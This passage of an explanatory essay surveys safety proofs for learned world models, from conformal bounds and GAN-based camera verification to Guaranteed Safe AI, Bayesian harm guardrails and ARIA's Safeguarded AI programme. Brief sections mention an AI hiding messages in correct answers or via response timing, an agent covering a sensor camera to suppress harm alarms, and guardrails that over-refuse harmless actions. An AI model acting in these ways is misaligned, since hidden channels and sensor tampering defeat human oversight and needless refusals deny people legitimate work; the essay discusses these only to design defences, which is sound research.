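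Geng and colleagues applied this to the largest gap between the two trajectories over 20 steps, so they did not need ε and L. For the cart with a pole, the 95% bound was 0.093. The pole must end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of vertical. Since the real angle may differ from the model's by up to 0.093 radians, the simulated pole must end within 0.116 radians (6.7 degrees). The share of successful cells that the verifier could prove fell from 85% to 13%. For the pendulum it fell from 93% to 65%, and for the car on a hill only from 96% to 94%. Part of the drop for the pole occurs because the bound adds the errors in all the state variables, so an error in the cart's speed also counts against the angle.

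The remaining guarantee is weaker than it looks because it allows 5% of all runs to break the bound, and those runs could all start in certified cells. If starts are spread evenly over the grid and 13% of them lie in certified cells, the guarantee would hold even if 38% of the runs from those cells failed. None of the 100 test runs from each certified cell failed, which is better evidence about those cells than the theorem provides. Geng and colleagues also widened only the final reachable set, so the result covers where the system ends up, not whether it was safe on the way. A later version of the paper adds a braking system but leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

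A guarantee of this kind can fail completely when the engineer uses it to design a new controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model is x′ = u, the true system is x′ = −(1 + x)·u, and x must never be negative. Suppose every calibration run lasts one second, starts with x between 0 and 1, and uses u = −1. The true x only grows, so all the runs are safe, and in 95% of them the model's error in x′ is at most 6.3. A standard design with this safety margin then requires u to be at least 6.3 − x. The model predicts that this will increase x, but in the true system it decreases x, which becomes negative in every run within a fifth of a second. Until then, the model's error under the new controller is at least 12.6, twice the margin.

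An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), proposes changing the controller in small steps. In its example, a car starts with a margin large enough to be safe, perhaps 2 metres, around a pedestrian's predicted path. After each round of driving, the engineer recalculates the margin from the new data and adds the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that the next change in driving could cause. This addition requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to cars, so this method also depends on prior knowledge.

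Another approach reweights the old runs by how likely they are under the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratios this requires are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and camera images are an extreme case. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) notes that a change in the surroundings causes the same problem even if the controller stays the same.

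The simplest remedy is to finish the controller before testing it on fresh runs, as in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025). If none of N runs fails, its formula gives the familiar upper limit of about 3/N on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that controller under the tested conditions.

### From the generated pictures to the road

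The complete proof for the grayscale braking problem covers 6,536 cells of starting states. From any of them, the simulated car stops in time if its camera returns only pictures that the GAN can generate. For the proof to cover a real car, the GAN would have to over-approximate the camera: for every state and road condition, some permitted latent value would have to produce a picture that leads to the same command as the real camera's picture. A deterministic model can't meet this requirement if rain and sunshine lead to different commands at the same distance. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their models to the camera either.

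Katz and colleagues measured how well their GAN covered the training images by finding the closest image it could generate to each one. This reveals scenes the generator can't produce. But a small difference in pixels doesn't guarantee a small difference in steering, and the training images show only 200 metres of one simulated runway. They also restricted the latent values to between −0.8 and 0.8 because more extreme values often produced flawed images, which changed the set of images the proof covers.

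Nobody has compared these models with a physical camera either. The pictures came from a flight simulator, a driving simulator and a set of standard control problems, and even the "real" system in the paper by Geng and colleagues is a simulation. The proofs also depend on the model of the vehicle. The modelled car slows by 2.53 metres per second each second with the brakes off, so a real car that rolls more freely would need more room to stop. The collisions found on the model may be more useful than the proofs, because an engineer can replay each one in a better simulator or on a test track.

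### Checks while the vehicle is moving

Some of the missing assumptions are easier to check during a drive than to prove beforehand. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a vehicle must keep checking whether the conditions of its validation still hold and work out what any change means for safe operation. Physical latent variables help with this checking. The car can calculate the sun's altitude from the time and its location and compare it with the range that the verifier covered, but it can't do this for a GAN's latent variables. Even an altitude within the range doesn't exclude fog or a hazard that the camera can't record.

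*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes updating the estimated model error continuously and withdrawing the certificate where data are scarce. In the paper's example, a delivery robot finds a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe because no forklift appears in the few recordings. With so little data, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments.

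A more direct check uses the proof's forward analysis, which calculates a range of possible commands for each set of states. If the car has a radar that measures the distance independently, a monitor can compare each actual command with the range for the current state. As long as every command is within its range and the vehicle model is right, the car stays inside the reachable set, whatever images the camera produces.

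When a command falls outside the range, the monitor has to take a safe action, such as braking fully, early enough to work. At 20 metres per second, the car in the model needs about 25 metres to stop, so an alarm at 20 metres comes too late. The engineer could instead have the monitor brake whenever the distance falls to the stopping distance plus a margin for delay. Preventing a collision with the obstacle would then depend on the radar, the brakes and the vehicle model rather than the learned camera.

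## Proposals for guaranteed safe AI and their demands on the world model

The proofs for the taxiing aircraft and the braking car each covered one controller and one hazard. Some researchers want similar proofs for far more capable AI systems, which might run power grids or design medicines. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The engineer has to trust the world model, but she doesn't have to understand how the AI system works, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

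### What the model has to cover

The definition requires the model to include every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects. It can leave out everything else. For example, proving that a lift never moves with its doors open doesn't require modelling where the passengers are going.

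The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The verifier can bound the average probability of harm under a distribution, but for a set it has to prove the specification for every member, as in the proofs over all compatible linear systems. Dalrymple's group wants to combine the two, using probabilities where there are grounds for them and sets elsewhere. For example, a model could list what a person might do without saying how likely each action is, and the proof would have to hold for every action on the list.

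The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models written by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
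| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The learned camera in the braking proofs would be at level 1. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, an approach the paper places at level 4 or 5. For systems that interact with human users, the economy or ecosystems, models may have to be learned, according to the paper.

One way to build the world model is to have language models write probabilistic programs that experts can read and audit. An audit can find a missing rule that no recorded run would reveal, but only if the auditor knows the rule. For example, an auditor can notice that the cart's program leaves out the wall only if they know the track has one. Another way is Bayesian learning, which gives a distribution over theories but usually has to be approximated. The most ambitious way is to derive the model from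 physics and require the system to stay within the conditions where the physics is known to hold. Even then, somebody has to measure facts that physics doesn't determine, such as the initial state of human cells.

The paper also discusses identifiability for specifications. When engineers infer what people want from their behaviour, several reward functions usually fit even unlimited data. A proof can therefore rely on a wrong reward function as well as a wrong world model.

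### Can a model of the physical world be good enough?

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs about the physical world apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". Dickson adds that a verifier would need detailed and complete measurements of the starting conditions, and could at best give guarantees over short periods. Engineers verified the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but no proof covered the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

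Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a general form of this objection. They argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a plan can succeed if its model is right about the situations it passes through. The taxi models, for example, found excellent routes through Manhattan without a coherent map. A safety proof has to cover everything that might happen, including situations that a successful plan never encounters.

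Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and it may need only rough limits on the starting conditions. The bounds on the heater and the wax worked this way. But the engineer still has to justify the 50-degree limit, and measurements alone can't do that. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber by three extra springs, but it has no certified error bound.

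Short-term guarantees can be enough if there is a reliable backup. If a backup controller can bring the system to safety from any state in some region, the verifier only has to repeatedly prove that the main controller will keep the system in that region for the next two steps. When the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over, as when the radar-based monitor brakes the car. Because each proof covers only two steps, model errors have little time to accumulate.

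In a comment on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware" and doubts that anybody can build models that are both sound and narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who has a guarantee. That goes too far, because a monitor can check the assumptions a guarantee depends on. Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration is harder to answer. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way.

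*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) states the objection more precisely for software that AI agents write. Certifying that a model has no relevant gap requires showing that it represents every condition that could matter. Reasoning within the model can't show this, because it can't reveal what the model omits. Real-world tests can narrow the gap, but in an open and changing world they can't prove that it is closed.

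### A DNA synthesiser and a chatbot

This objection is more serious for some specifications than for others. For machines that make DNA to order, for example, Dalrymple's group proposes rejecting any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body.

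Ammann proposes a narrower test, which would show that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein it encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells and establishing that no pair lets the virus in. Each check concerns a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is the usual drawback of an over-approximation. Its soundness would depend on a complete list of surface proteins and a model of their interactions that never misses a way in. The test also wouldn't detect toxins that work without infecting anybody.

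Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes in a comment on the same essay that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences, and that a machine be built that provably makes nothing else. The world model then has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, not the biology. Engineers design such machines and can inspect them, so they don't have to infer the whole model from data. But the proof doesn't show that the permitted sequences are safe. If someone can join several of them into a dangerous one, the machine can meet its specification and still contribute to a disaster.

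*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) narrows the problem in a similar way for AI agents that act through software tools. The model describes what each tool can change, and before an operation runs, a checker requires a proof that it respects an agreed contract. Nobody has to model the agent's reasoning. However, the model must cover every relevant change during execution, including changes made by others, so the designers have to restrict access to the system.

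For a chatbot, the specification might be that no answer ever leads to harm. If the model over-approximates people by allowing a reader to do anything after reading an answer, then a crime could follow even a weather forecast, and the verifier can't approve any answer. To approve some answers, the engineer has to rule out certain human reactions, but no established theory would justify this, so Dickson's objection succeeds here. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for this approach and recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

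Even in those areas, a very capable AI system might hide a message to its human users in a correct solution. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter points out that the time the system takes to answer could carry further information.

### Bounding harm over all plausible theories

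If several theories remain plausible, an AI system can be required to respect the most pessimistic of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out when this gives a guarantee. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of the observations and assigns a probability of harm to each possible action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory in a finite or countably infinite list. As data arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

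The system ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

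true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

A guardrail can therefore reject every action for which the right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. When the data come from the true theory, this reciprocal doesn't increase on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. In that case the system always keeps the true theory, because this lower bound is more than α and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most one.

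The two heater models show what happens when the data never distinguish between two theories. Suppose the system gives a prior of 0.9 to the model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and a prior of 0.1 to the model with a = 1.3 and b = 1. Both predict the same data under the usual controller, so the posteriors stay at 0.9 and 0.1 forever. The system considers switching the control off for ten steps, starting one degree from the target. Harm is defined as a deviation of more than ten degrees, which is practically impossible under the first model and practically certain under the second. The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 10%. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.004, the system keeps both models, its bound on the probability of harm is 100%, and the guardrail rejects the action.

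The guardrail has prevented an accident if the second model is true, but if the first is true, it will keep rejecting a harmless action however long the heater runs. The experiment with u = −0.4x can end these unnecessary rejections, and the guardrail would permit it because deviations shrink under both models.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler theorem for independent observations from a fixed distribution. The method selects the single theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, and they prove that this theory's estimate of harm is high enough after some finite but unspecified number of observations. The theorem requires all theories to predict different data. Suppose a shorter interruption of the heater's control causes harm with probability 10% under the first model and 50% under the second. The products are 0.09 and 0.05, so the method selects the first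 model and reports 10%, even if the second is true.

Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If every theory on the list describes a track without a wall, the guarantee doesn't apply to a cart that can hit one. The engineer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. She can base it on the smallest prior if the list is finite, but an infinite list has no smallest prior, so no α is certain to be small enough.

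The data may also fail to separate a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, the ratio of the two theories' posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Suppose an agent could cover the camera above the overheating wax. If the true theory counts such tampering as harm, a guardrail that keeps both theories could reject the action the first time the agent proposes it. If the tampering succeeds, the missing alarm counts as evidence against the true theory.

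Bengio's group tested the guardrails in a simulation in which an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, and any reward above a set limit caused an explosion. With 1,024 equally likely strings, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories.

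The group lists excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating posteriors and the danger that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that, when used with a guardrail, raises the odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. It also notes that refusing to act can be dangerous, so an agent needs a cautious default action.

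### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to put such ideas into practice. Its first thesis appeared in February 2024, and a revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within verified limits. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models that the proofs depend on. One part of the programme would adapt frontier AI systems to help build these models, for example by extracting equations from scientific papers or conjecturing models from data alone.

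The thesis's criteria for early applications were that scientists already understood the main processes, could measure them in sufficient detail, and didn't face extreme sensitivity to initial conditions. These criteria exclude many of the cases where data leave a model undetermined. The thesis's example specification is more demanding because it limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. As with the two medical treatments, outcome rates may give only an upper bound on this probability.

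In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities this team was supposed to develop would probably soon arrive without it. The programme would instead expand its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof.

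In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and the need was most urgent in cybersecurity. Existing projects on physical systems could finish. One of them interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains.

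Ammann then took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), attributes the new direction to the pace of AI progress and the lower chance of a timely international consensus on gatekeepers. Neither reason concerns whether world models can be identified from data. The £18 million intended for machine learning went to the toolkit.

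The programme still includes world models but no longer funds a dedicated effort to train AI systems to build them. The toolkit is to include a common language for models that combine discrete change, continuous change, probabilities and sets of possibilities. It will also have a database for models and their proofs, and tools for people and AI agents to write models, audit them and check them against observations during operation.

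By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Verifying software avoids much of the identification problem, because engineers can read a program instead of inferring it from its behaviour. They still need assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do.

Ammann's thesis leaves models of epidemics, the climate and the economy for later, and suggests that verification of these models may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because two different epidemics can be consistent with the same wastewater readings even if hospitals could cope with only one of them.
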